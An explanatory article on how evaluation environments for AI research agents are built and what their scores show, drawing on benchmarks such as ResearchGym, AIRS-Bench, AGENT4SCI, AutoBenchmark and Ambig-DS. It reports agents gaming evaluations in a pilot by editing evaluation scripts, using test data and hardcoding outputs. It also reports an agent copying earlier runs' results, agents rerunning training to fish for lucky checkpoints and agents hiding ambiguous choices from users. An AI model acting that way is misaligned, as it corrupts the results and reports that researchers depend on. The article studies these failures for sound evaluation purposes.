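# Evaluation environments for AI research agents: how tasks, task families and graders affect what their results show

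## What an evaluation environment contains

An AI research agent is an AI model with tools that plans and runs experiments or analyses over many steps to answer a question or improve a result. In most tests, the work is programming. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes the agent's objective as an artifact, such as a trained model, a faster piece of code or an answer, that scores highly on a task-specific function. Some systems do more of a researcher's job. The AI Scientist, presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026), also generates research ideas, writes the manuscript and reviews it. AI companies already give agents real work. OpenAI says agents finish 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

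An evaluation environment is everything an agent encounters during a test: the task description, data, code, tools, budget and grader. Because the builders fix all of these beforehand, two agents can start under the same conditions and another team can rerun the test. Researchers test agents this way because an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 complete runs and found that many failures could not be seen in the final report. An agent might report a result that its code did not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran.

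The suites of 2023 and 2024 took many of their tasks from contests. MLAgentBench and MLE-bench drew on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and set time limits of 5 and 24 hours respectively. RE-Bench instead used seven hand-made engineering problems. Later suites drew increasingly on published papers, as *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) does. Runs have also grown longer. In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), one run of 100 experiments can take a few days, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a trial in which agents shared a preprint server for twelve weeks.

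Every agent combines a model with a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. A score measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so experimenters who want to study one have to hold the other constant. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models in the same scaffold, while Zou and colleagues ran six scaffolds on one model, GPT-5.4.

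### The parts in order

The task description states the goal, the measure of success and the limits on what the agent may change. These limits keep the agent working on the question the task is meant to study. In *Scientist World*, a collection of 1,000 environments that AI agents built from published papers, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) give the example of a task to improve Mamba, a neural network design. An agent could raise the score by replacing Mamba with a Transformer, a different design, but the result would not show how to improve Mamba.

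A task is well-posed if its builders have fixed the goal, the data and the measure of success before the agent starts. As a practical test, Anthropic asks whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a result. Much research is not well-posed in this sense. Only 30 of the 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues assembled have a target that a program can compute. In the other 70, nothing in the environment shows the agent whether it is making progress.

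The next components are the starting code and the data. Each AutoLab task starts with a working but deliberately unoptimised program. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) supplies no starting solution, which makes the job longer. The data are usually split into training data from which a model learns, validation data for checking progress, and test data that the builders withhold.

Tools typically include a command line, a code editor and access to processors. An environment can also prohibit certain actions. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of seven tasks for a single graphics card, bars agents from using the internet, installing software or editing the file that computes the score. It disqualifies runs if a later audit of the logs shows that they broke these rules.

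A budget caps the hours, money, experiments or tokens (units of text that a model reads and writes) that a run may use. AutoLab allows 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) explains that clock time is an awkward unit because it depends on the speed of both the model and the evaluation program. A team of agents working in parallel can also do far more computation in an hour than one agent can.

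While working, the agent sees a score, usually on validation data. It can use this score for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score. This strategy is crude but works surprisingly well. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the simplest agent kept a change only if the validation score improved. Its average gain on the hidden test was 0.192 of the measure's full range, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which used an elaborate tree search.

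When the budget runs out, one version becomes the final submission. Lu and colleagues lock the agent's method at this point, before loading the hidden test, so the agent cannot adjust its method to the test. The hidden test consists of data for the same task that are never shown to the agent.

An environment can hide its test data from the agent and still show it the score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reproduces the rules of a task in which a judging program evaluates each submission on hidden data and prints the result. The agent may submit again after two minutes, and its best score counts. Such rules let an agent hill-climb on data it cannot read. In *1GC-7RC*, four of the seven tasks have no separate test data, and their final scores come from validation data.

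The grader is the program, model or person that turns the agent's output into a score or verdict. Programs are quick and consistent, but Anthropic warns that they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Models handle free-form work better, but someone has to check their grades against those of human experts. Any grader carries a risk of reward hacking, where the agent raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Xu and colleagues used a separate agent to look for such shortcuts while they built AutoLab, which gives a score of zero to any run that alters a protected file.

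The last component is the baseline, the existing result that the agent starts from or competes with. It may be a weak first attempt or the best method that human experts have published, so beating the baseline can mean very different things.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent receives a classifier that sorts photographs of leaves by disease. The agent has 12 hours to make it more accurate using the same training photographs. The visible score comes from 1,000 validation photographs, and the hidden test uses another 1,000. The starting classifier gets 80% right on both.

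The agent runs the code and confirms the 80%. It tries a larger network, gets 79% and discards the change. It adds rotated copies of the training photographs, gets 82% and keeps them. After forty versions, the best one scores 86%. The environment locks that version and runs it on the hidden photographs, where it gets 83% right.

The 80% gives the starting point but doesn't show how hard it was to gain the next few points. If someone built the first classifier in an afternoon, routine tuning might have added just as much.

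The 86% shows that one version out of forty did well on those particular photographs, probably with some luck. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 83%, the standard error on 1,000 photographs is √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If all forty versions had a true accuracy of 83% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would on average score about 85.5%. Real versions share most of their mistakes, so luck raises the best score by less, but the effect still grows with the number of versions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes more generally how the gap between score and true quality may widen as the search gets deeper.

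An agent could also reach the 86% by cheating. If it found the validation labels on the disk, it could copy them into its program and raise the visible score without improving its classifier. *AIRA_2* (2026) prevents this by computing the visible score elsewhere, so the agent receives the score but not the labels.

The gap between visible and hidden scores can be much larger than three points. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports error scores, where lower is better, from a task on recordings of Quran recitation. One run had an error of 0.0075 on the visible recordings and 0.0869 on the hidden ones. A second run had errors of 0.0441 and 0.0796. The first run's error was about a sixth of the second's on the visible recordings but higher on the hidden ones.

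The 83% is better evidence, because the agent didn't use those photographs to make any choices. It should be compared with the old classifier's 80% on the same photographs. If the new classifier corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, the three-point gain has a standard error of about 0.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But 83% is an average over all 1,000 hidden photographs. Suppose 100 of them show a rare disease, and the new classifier gets 50 of these right where the old one got 70. The average still rises because gains on the other 900 outweigh the loss, but the new classifier is worse for a farmer whose crop has that disease. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) warns that a mean can go up in this way while performance on the hard parts collapses.

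The result can also look large or small depending on the scale. If the baseline scores 80%, the agent 83% and the best human solution 90%, AutoLab's linear formula gives the agent (83 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.3, the fraction of the gap between baseline and expert that it closed. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the expert's, which gives 0.92.

### Three claims

People draw three conclusions from a run like this one: that the agent raised this score, that the method it found works elsewhere, and that the agent can do research. They often move from one conclusion to the next without new evidence.

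For the leaf classifier, the hidden test is good evidence that the agent raised this score. The evidence behind published results is often weaker. Lu and colleagues ran agents on ten of their cheaper environments. The agents beat the original paper's method in 84% of attempts when they had its code, and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. Lu and colleagues describe the second result as surpassing human researchers 74% of the time, which their evidence does not fully support. The tasks are scaled-down versions of the papers' experiments, and each score comes from a single run. The score also averages the visible and hidden portions, so half of it comes from data the agent could tune against.

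A method's gain transfers if it survives when the method is applied to new data, models or kinds of task. The hidden leaf photographs cannot test transfer if they come from the same farms and cameras as the others. For example, an agent might have learned to correct the colour cast of one camera, which would work on the hidden test but fail on pictures from a phone. A held-out benchmark, which is a separate benchmark not used during development, would expose this failure. Here it could be a collection of leaf photographs from another country.

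One good method cannot establish that the agent can do research. Fifty more sets of photographs would help less than one might expect, because they would form a task family, a group of tasks with the same structure, where success on one predicts success on the others. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) used the same tasks for training and testing in its three scientific environments, and it states that the results therefore do not show how the system would do on unseen tasks. Research also includes choosing a question worth asking, and in the leaf example the builders had done this before the agent started.

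Two results from autumn 2026 seem to conflict. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents a working solution and up to 12 hours for each of 100 problems from five scientific areas. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the expert solutions on 86% and 81% of the problems respectively, mostly by adapting or combining established methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores, a practice that Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

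The two findings are compatible if current agents are much better at adapting known methods to a clear target than at inventing new methods. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Owen and Bye used only one paper and models that already have successors. Two successors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data.

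Other researchers do not use a single score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished conference submissions and had the people who wrote those submissions review the agents' papers. This comes closer to testing research ability, but another team cannot rerun an expert's judgement as it can a hidden test.

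## How research problems are turned into scored tasks

A hidden test can grade an answer only if someone has already made the question precise. In ordinary research, that often happens late. A group may work for months before it knows which measurement would answer its question, or whether its data can answer it.

Most builders of evaluation environments save some work by starting from published research. A paper that introduces a machine-learning method usually comes with a goal, a dataset, a measure of success and the scores of older methods. The builders then have to hide the new method, check that everything else still runs, and stop the agent from finding the answer elsewhere.

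### Hiding a known answer

Garikaparthi and colleagues took this route with ResearchGym, which appeared in February 2026. They started with 1,387 papers that four AI conferences had highlighted in 2025. GPT-5 read each paper and recorded, among other things, whether its evaluation was objective, whether its code was public and how much GPU memory its experiments needed. The researchers used these records to narrow the set to 90 papers, then examined those by hand and kept five, on subjects ranging from reinforcement learning to processing text about materials.

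The researchers deleted the new method from each paper's code and kept the datasets, the older methods and the evaluation scripts. To check the resulting environment, they put the method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. Without this check, nobody could tell whether an agent had failed at the research or the environment was broken. A person also confirmed that the starting code ran and contained no hint of the deleted method.

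The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks, most of which test a method on another dataset or in another setting. The agent receives the goal, the rules and a table of results with an empty row for its own method. In the materials task, for example, it must improve the way a language model splits scientific text into tokens. The score depends on how well the model then performs on 12 sub-tasks, such as picking out named materials. The agent has 12 hours and a $10 budget for model calls.

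AIRS-Bench, also from February 2026, keeps less of the original research. Lupidi and colleagues reduced each of its 20 tasks to a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the problem is to solve short arithmetic word problems, the dataset is the public SVAMP collection, and the metric is the share of correct answers. The agent has to write a program that produces a file of 300 numbers, one for each test question. The agent can read the scoring script but not the correct answers.

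The team found these tasks by searching public leaderboards for datasets with separate training and test data and a best result published between 2020 and 2025. It then checked by hand that the published score was right and that the paper had used the same split and metric. This produced about 100 tasks. To save computation, the team kept 20 tasks on which its agents' average scores were within 0.02 of their averages on the full set.

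Because the tasks use different metrics, the scores need a common scale before anyone can average them. If s\* is the best possible score on a task, Lupidi and colleagues first convert a score s into φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s\*|. Cutting the distance to perfection by a factor of ten then always counts the same. The normalised score is

(φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(published) − φ(worst)),

where "worst" is the lowest score that any tested agent obtained and "published" is the best result in the literature. Suppose the worst agent gets 50% of the answers right, the best published method 90%, and the agent of interest 80%. Its normalised score is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.57. If someone later tests an agent that gets only 10% right, the same 80% becomes 0.68, although the agent has not improved.

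Both teams also had to guard against contamination, which occurs when the answer is in a model's training data or the model can look it up. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 because these probably came out after the tested models' training data ended. They also limited web search to pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers. This protection is weaker for newer models, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include all five papers.

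Lupidi and colleagues removed the test answers from the data and withheld the title, method and score of the best published paper. These steps control what the agent can access during a run, but the model may already have learned the same information in training. For example, the best published result on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, dates from 2020, years before developers trained the models in this test.

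Both suites were hard for the agents of early 2026. In ResearchGym, an agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times and beat the strongest supplied baseline in one of the 15 runs. The task in that run was to develop methods for explaining predictions about time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one of the task's two measures, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the withheld method. On the other measure, GPT-5's best score was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573.

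Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried two commercial scaffolds. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 failed to produce a valid result on the main sub-task of three papers. Codex with GPT-5.2 produced valid results for all five papers and averaged 62% of the withheld methods' scores. Such percentages can make an agent look more successful than it was. In the task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, GPT-5's best run reached 94% of the withheld method's score but was still worse than the baseline it started from.

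Because the builders know the deleted method, they can also test whether an agent struggles more to find an idea or to carry it out. In a few extra runs, they described the method's main idea to the agent. On the task about new categories, it then reached 78.5% accuracy, below the supplied baseline's 86.8%. They conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one, though with so few runs this is tentative.

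AIRS-Bench gave similar results with weaker models. Lupidi and colleagues combined six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, with three scaffolds to make 14 agents. Each agent attempted each task at least ten times, with 24 hours per run. Fewer than 60% of the runs ended in a valid submission. At least one run beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks, and only 1.58% of agent-task pairs exceeded it.

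The four wins needed no new ideas. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, an agent got 93.1% right by combining the predictions of two language models, while the published method used one model and got 90.5%. On WinoGrande, the agent fine-tuned a newer model than the one in the 2020 paper. On a ride-share forecasting task, the agent trained a small network on the task's dataset, while the published score came from a general forecasting model that its developers had not trained on that data. The best published result is therefore an uneven standard, because researchers may have competed for years to improve it on a popular problem and hardly tried on a neglected one.

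Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and later agents did far better on tasks made in a similar way, as the Scientist World results showed.

### Repairing real research code

ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench gave agents environments that people had already cleaned up. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported results without that cleanup. The study tested how far agents could improve the best published models on scientific problems, such as forecasting the carbon in forests or finding dead trees in aerial photographs. Its suite, AGENT4SCI, contains 20 published benchmarks with 25 tasks from 11 sciences.

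An initial pilot used 12 tasks from five benchmarks. An agent received the paper, with the code and data as the scientists had released them, and had to improve the reported metric. On five of the 12 tasks, it gamed the evaluation severely. For example, it reported results from only a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the evaluation script and wrote the final outputs directly into the code.

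Zhong and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad intent. Scientific code often lacks a clear definition of the metric, a fixed split of the data or a complete evaluation script. An agent that has to raise a score must then make choices the original scientists never wrote down, and some of those choices raise the score by themselves.

The team began the repairs by reproducing each paper's main result. For three benchmarks, it had to supply a training program missing from the original release. Some of the original procedures were also unsound. CarbonGlobe, the benchmark on forest carbon, had used the test set to choose which version of its model to report. The team set aside part of the training data for this choice instead, and the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604.

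When Zhong and colleagues say an agent improved on the published best, they mean their own reproduction of that result, which can score differently from the original. For a benchmark on farm terraces, licensing restrictions made images from five countries unavailable. These were the hardest regions, and without them the baseline scored 69.9 instead of the published 57.2. The difference can matter even more directly when gains are small. On a benchmark for classifying changing objects in the sky, Claude Opus 4.6 improved the reproduced score from 82.79 to 83.47, just below the 83.50 in the original paper.

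After the repairs, the team put the test data in a separate container that the working agent could not reach. The agent submitted its best model, a second agent ran that model on the test data, and a third audited the logs for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked on all 20 benchmarks, with eight graphics processors (GPUs) and 12 hours per run. The auditors flagged none of these runs.

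The change from five gamed tasks out of 12 to no flagged runs out of 80 is too large to attribute to chance. But several things changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. The main suite contained many tasks that were not in the pilot, the metrics were now clear, the test data had been removed, and other agents did the scoring and auditing. The instructions for the main runs also banned cheating, which alone may have a large effect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments for a different project, agents rarely cheated once the instructions prohibited it.

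Some of the repairs also make certain actions impossible. An agent with no access to the test set cannot report its score on the easiest part of it, even if it would have done so with access. During early trials of ResearchGym, Claude Code could not generate some data it needed, so it searched the disk, found the folders of earlier runs and copied their results. Garikaparthi and colleagues then isolated the workspaces to prevent this. They still had to discard another Claude Code result, in which the agent had presented scores from two incompatible versions of a model as one method's results. AGENT4SCI blocks this too, because the agent that reports the test score is not the one that built the model.

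Researchers could find the cause by rerunning the same agents on the 12 pilot tasks and adding one repair at a time: first the ban on cheating, then the clear metric, then the removal of the test data. Until someone does this, the pilot is good evidence that raw research code makes an unreliable test, and the main runs are good evidence that the repairs work as a set.

The audit found no cheating in 80 runs, but the true rate may not be zero. The auditors can recognise blatant cheating, since they caught all five known cases from the pilot and did so again when the team repeated the check with models from three companies. Zhong and colleagues say they cannot rule out subtler kinds, such as a convenient reading of the task. Even with perfect auditors, 80 clean runs would be compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 4%, by the usual rule that the upper limit is three divided by the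 number of trials.

### What the average gain hides

Zhong and colleagues report gains relative to the baseline. If b is the baseline score and s the agent's score, the gain is (s − b)/|b| when higher scores are better and (b − s)/|b| when lower scores are better. The mean gain over the 20 benchmarks was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4. On every benchmark, at least one of the four agents improved on the baseline, but Opus did worse than the baseline on two.

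Two of the 20 benchmarks account for 53% of Opus's mean gain of 10.4%. Opus gained 64.4% on PFDelta, which concerns power flow in electricity grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, which concerns images of Mars. Its mean gain on the other 18 is 5.4%.

| Gain over the baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 benchmarks | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Median | 5.6% | 8.5% |
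| Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| PFDelta | 64.4% | 91.0% |
| Mars-Bench | 46.4% | 61.4% |

Some of this imbalance comes from the formula, because a low starting score makes an improvement look larger in relative terms. On one part of Mars-Bench, Opus swapped the network that detects cone-shaped landforms for another well-known one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4, a gain of 84%. A method that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most about 11%.

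Luck also affects the scores. The team repeated the Opus runs three times on six benchmarks. The gain on Mars-Bench was nearly the same each time, but the four PFDelta results, including the original, were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. If the lowest had replaced the first, Opus's mean over all 20 benchmarks would have been 8.7%, below Sonnet's. The team therefore warns against using the averages to rank agents.

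The skills in the last column are three sets of written instructions that tell the agent to review the literature and favour bold ideas, to keep all its processors busy, and to ask itself every hour whether it is only adjusting settings. With them, Opus's mean gain rose to 20.1% and GPT-5.4's to 8.1%. Opus did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, so a few lucky runs cannot explain the whole difference. But the median rose much less than the mean. Zhong and colleagues wrote the skills after studying how agents had failed on these benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the gains may not fully carry over to others.

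The team's main conclusion is that the gains without skills came almost entirely from familiar engineering. The agents tuned learning rates, enlarged networks, swapped in newer ones and combined several models. Opus tuned settings on 56% of the tasks and changed the network's design on 44%. The agents still did more than an automatic search could have done. When the team allowed Opus to adjust only the existing settings, its gain fell from 46.4% to 4.3% on Mars-Bench and from 64.4% to 4.6% on PFDelta.

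"Almost entirely" seems too strong for PFDelta, where the agent added a form of the evaluation metric to the network's training loss. The team describes this as a "domain insight" in its own appendix. PFDelta accounts for 31% of Opus's total gain. Routine engineering therefore appears to have produced most of the improvement and nearly all of the improved benchmarks, but one idea about the problem produced a large part of the average gain.

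PFDelta also shows that a task can have a clear metric and still miss its purpose. Engineers can already calculate power flows with a numerical solver, and the benchmark exists because a neural network might do it faster. But the scoring script measures only how far an answer violates the balance of power, not how long it took. Zhong and colleagues point out that on the benchmark's small grids, an agent could call the ordinary solver and get a nearly perfect score. With skills, Opus used the network for a first estimate, then refined it numerically until the violation almost disappeared, which gave the 91.0% in the table. This approach is physically sensible, but the score does not show whether it saves time.

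For a three-day experiment, the team therefore switched to a grid with 2,000 nodes and penalised slow answers. GPT-5.4 with skills again combined a network with a solver. This cut the error by 99.5% and took less than 20 times as long as the network alone, so the approach had merit when speed counted. Extra time did not help on every task. In a three-day run on CarbonGlobe, GPT-5.4 lowered the validation error from 0.604 to 0.379 by blending many models, but it submitted a single model, which had an error of 0.753 on the hidden test. The validation and test errors are therefore not quite comparable.

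### Which problems pass the filters

All of these results concern problems that somebody selected because an agent could work on them. For half of AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues documented the selection in detail. They began with the 497 papers that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025 for its track on datasets and benchmarks. Of these, 207 concerned a science. Claude Opus 4.6 checked them against seven criteria:

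- there is a separate test set, or enough structure to make one
- the data fit into 512 gigabytes
- the baseline trains within six hours on one GPU
- the task involves training a model
- the best published result leaves room for improvement
- the validation and test data resemble each other
- the code and data are open

Seventy papers passed. Two people repeated the check and left 40, and a closer look at the papers and their code left ten.

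The 98% rejection rate (10 of 497 papers were kept) exaggerates how rare suitable problems are. More than half of the papers were dropped because they were not about science, and the team rejected some of the last 30 because they were too narrow or added little variety. A better measure is the share of scientific benchmarks that met all seven criteria, which was 19% (40 of 207). But for each of these benchmarks, somebody had already turned a scientific question into data and a score. The share among research questions in general must be much smaller.

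This creates a selection effect. Suppose agents succeed on a fraction a of the problems that pass the filter and a fraction b of the rest, and that a fraction p of all problems pass. Their overall success rate is pa + (1 − p)b. If p is 0.19 and agents succeed on every problem that passes (a = 1), their overall rate could still be anywhere from 19% to 100%, depending on b. A suite made only of problems that passed cannot measure b.

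The criteria favour conditions in which hill-climbing works, which gives reason to expect b to be lower than a. The most obvious of these conditions is fast training. An agent with eight GPUs for 12 hours has 96 GPU-hours. Training a model for one chemistry task takes a minute, so the agent can make thousands of attempts, but fully training the astronomy baseline takes 22.5 GPU-hours, so it can make only four.

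The results fit this explanation. The best agent's median gain is 2.6% on the five benchmarks where the full baseline takes nine GPU-hours or more, compared with 11.8% on the other 15. But five benchmarks is a small sample, and they differ from the rest in other ways. One of the five, ProteinGym, starts from the top method on a well-known leaderboard, which leaves less room for improvement.

The requirement that validation and test data resemble each other has a similar effect. A change that raises the visible score will then probably raise the hidden one too. The team had good reason to require this, since an agent without a useful signal can only guess. But scientists often want a model for a new region, instrument or species, where success on the old data is a poor guide. In the first check, only 53% of the scientific papers met this criterion, and only 43% met the one on training time.

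Requiring a settled metric excludes even more problems. Garikaparthi and colleagues left out theoretical and analytical papers because judging such work takes experts. Companies also have many questions with no agreed measure of success, and suites of this kind never include them.

Tasks that pass the filters can still require work that no one has set up in advance. ResearchGym's materials task had a fixed metric and fixed test data, but the best known solution, from the original paper, relied on a new dataset built from thousands of collected documents. The agents never tried to build such a dataset and instead wrote rules for matching patterns in the text.

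Selection might also make the possible gains look smaller than they are on other problems. Problems with clean data and a public metric attract competition, so the easy improvements may already have been made. In AGENT4SCI, half of the original papers had already tuned the baseline. Ordinary engineering might bring much faster progress on a neglected problem in a company or a small scientific field, provided that someone first decides what to measure. The filtered suites show what agents can do after that decision, but they don't help much in estimating how often people can make it with little effort.

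### Environments written by agents

People did most of the repair work in AGENT4SCI, and it took considerable effort. Agents can take over part of this work. In Scientist World, they built environments from existing papers. Designing a benchmark from scratch is harder because the agent also has to decide what is worth measuring. Li and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this in October 2026 with a system called AutoBenchmark.

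In AutoBenchmark, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 creates a set of ten tasks to test research agents. For each task, it writes the instructions, the files the solver will see, the grading criteria and a reference solution. Muse Spark and a smaller Meta model then attempt the tasks, and the creator studies their attempts and revises the set. This cycle repeats ten times. The aim is to make tasks that are hard for current models but still worth solving.

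A low score alone would be a poor reason to admit a task, because the easiest way to make solvers fail is to set an impossible one. The system therefore has two admission checks. Before any solver starts, it runs the creator's reference solution through the real grader, and the solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1. This shows that the task is possible under its own rules, but not that the rules are sensible, since the creator wrote both the solution and the criteria.

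The other check covers quality. A reviewing model judges whether the tasks measure what they claim to, are correct, are feasible for a solver, are useful, and are good enough overall. The creator can build on a version only if it passes on all five criteria. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest solver score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but failed on feasibility. The creator went back to the third version, and its eighth attempt passed on all five with a solver score of 43.5.

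The reviewing model found faults that could not be seen in the scores. In one set of tasks, the files given to the solver contained notes that disclosed the answers. For instance, a supposedly neutral table came with a remark that it lacked the results a critic had asked for, which was what the solver was supposed to work out. Solvers did very well on these tasks, as they would have if the tasks had simply been easy.

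In another set, solvers had to repair faulty training programs, but the bugs were textbook ones, such as forgetting to reset the gradients between training steps. Programmers have discussed these bugs online for years, so a model could recall the fix without investigating. In a third case, the creator cited a chapter of a book on causal inference, but the file it had saved was a university department's home page. A missing source like this can occur whether the score is high or low.

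Li and colleagues varied the amount of human direction to see what people add. In one run the creator chose everything itself. In others it received either one sentence about what to measure or a detailed specification and selected source material. They then gave the finished benchmarks to Claude Opus 5, which had not helped create them.

Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on the benchmark the creator built without direction, so that benchmark could hardly separate strong models. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies to reviewers resolve the criticism, it scored 83.1 when a person supplied one sentence of direction and 65.9 when a person supplied the detailed specification. On a benchmark about recognising research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

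The large gap between 98.0 and 65.9 is hard to interpret because the undirected result comes from a single run, for which the creator chose a different subject. Comparing 83.1 with 65.9 is fairer because the subject is the same, but the detailed specification came with curated sources, and either the specification or the sources could explain the difference. The 6.3-point gap on failed ideas is small for a set of ten tasks, where one task can move the average by up to ten points.

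A further experiment controls for more of this. After the creator had spent five rounds on a benchmark of bugs that silently harm model training, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, and the other received three pieces of advice: give the solver a job that lasts several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing how the program behaves. Muse Spark's score ended at 88.1 without the advice and 64.2 with it. A smaller model from Nvidia, whose attempts at the tasks the creator had never seen, fell from 83.8 to 48.8. Both copies started from the same point, so the advice is the most likely cause of the difference, though this experiment too had only one run of each kind.

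The advice changed how the benchmark worked but not its subject. Someone experienced in building tests could have given the same advice for almost any subject, so developers might be able to write such guidance down once and reuse it. It may be harder to write guidance on which subjects deserve a benchmark.

Trusting the low scores also requires trusting the checks behind them. Muse Spark created the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and gave the five verdicts on quality. If it misunderstands a subject, it may write a wrong answer key, a reference solution that matches the key and a favourable review. Testing other models would not expose the error, because their correct answers would be marked wrong and the task would appear difficult.

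## Unclear questions and untidy company data

Most of the tasks described so far specify what the agent should predict and how the grader will score the result. At work, people often give an analyst only a goal and some files. A manager who asks for a demand forecast may not say whether demand means orders placed or orders delivered. Such a task is underspecified because its description and data allow more than one reasonable reading.

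An agent that does badly on an underspecified task may have misread the question or done poor work. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by taking clear tasks, making them unclear and changing nothing else.

### When a clear task becomes unclear

Stoisser and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk made unclear tasks from two existing suites. They took 51 tasks from DSBench, a collection of prediction problems on tables, and gave each a second plausible quantity to predict. They also removed the measure of success from the instructions of 61 MLE-bench tasks. Each unclear task is paired with its original, and the same grader scores both.

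They define ambiguity in terms of framings. A framing is a pair θ = (T, M), where T is the target, the quantity to predict, and M is the measure of success, along with the form of answer it requires. Let C be the set of framings that fit both the instructions and the data. A task is clear if C has exactly one member and ambiguous if it has more than one. An ideal agent asks for clarification when the task is ambiguous and otherwise gets on with the work. The grader scores an ambiguous task by its original framing, but the researchers want the agent to notice that it can't know that framing and don't expect it to guess.

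In one original task, the agent has to predict the column "count" in bike-sharing demand data. The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a column called "val_2" and changed the instruction to "predict value". The score depends only on the predictions for val_1.

An obviously wrong decoy would have revealed the answer. To make a believable one, the researchers scored each row using features that have little to do with the true target, sorted the rows by that score, and assigned them the true target's values in sorted order. The decoy therefore has the same spread of values as the true target but depends on other features. They then added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well. In 44 of the 51 tasks, the two prediction scores were within 0.10 of each other.

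Removing the measure of success from a task's instructions can lead an agent to submit the wrong kind of answer. One MLE-bench task is to find photographs that contain a cactus. The grader uses ROC-AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank photographs with a cactus above those without one, so the agent should submit probabilities. The altered instructions mention only a standard evaluation procedure. An agent that assumes the measure is accuracy may submit yes-or-no answers, which lose most of the ranking.

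Five agents, all using the same scaffold, attempted the tasks under three conditions. They received the original task, the unclear task with nobody to ask, or the unclear task with a chance to ask one question of under 50 words. They could look at the data before asking but could not train any models. A separate model then answered truthfully, but only about the missing target or measure. These are the results for the 51 tasks with two possible targets:

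| Agent | Score, original task | Score, unclear task | Score, one question allowed | Wrong target, unclear task | Wrong target, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

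On the unclear tasks, the agents submitted a working model of the wrong quantity 39% to 63% of the time. This error rate is unsurprising, since even a perfect analyst guessing between two equally plausible columns would be wrong about half the time. The bigger problem is that no agent told the user about the choice in more than 4% of its final answers, even when it had acknowledged the ambiguity in its working notes. In the bike-sharing task, one agent made up a composite target that nothing in the files supported.

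Agents allowed to ask one question recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score, depending on the agent. GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong target in 24% of tasks, presumably because it did not ask a question or asked about something else.

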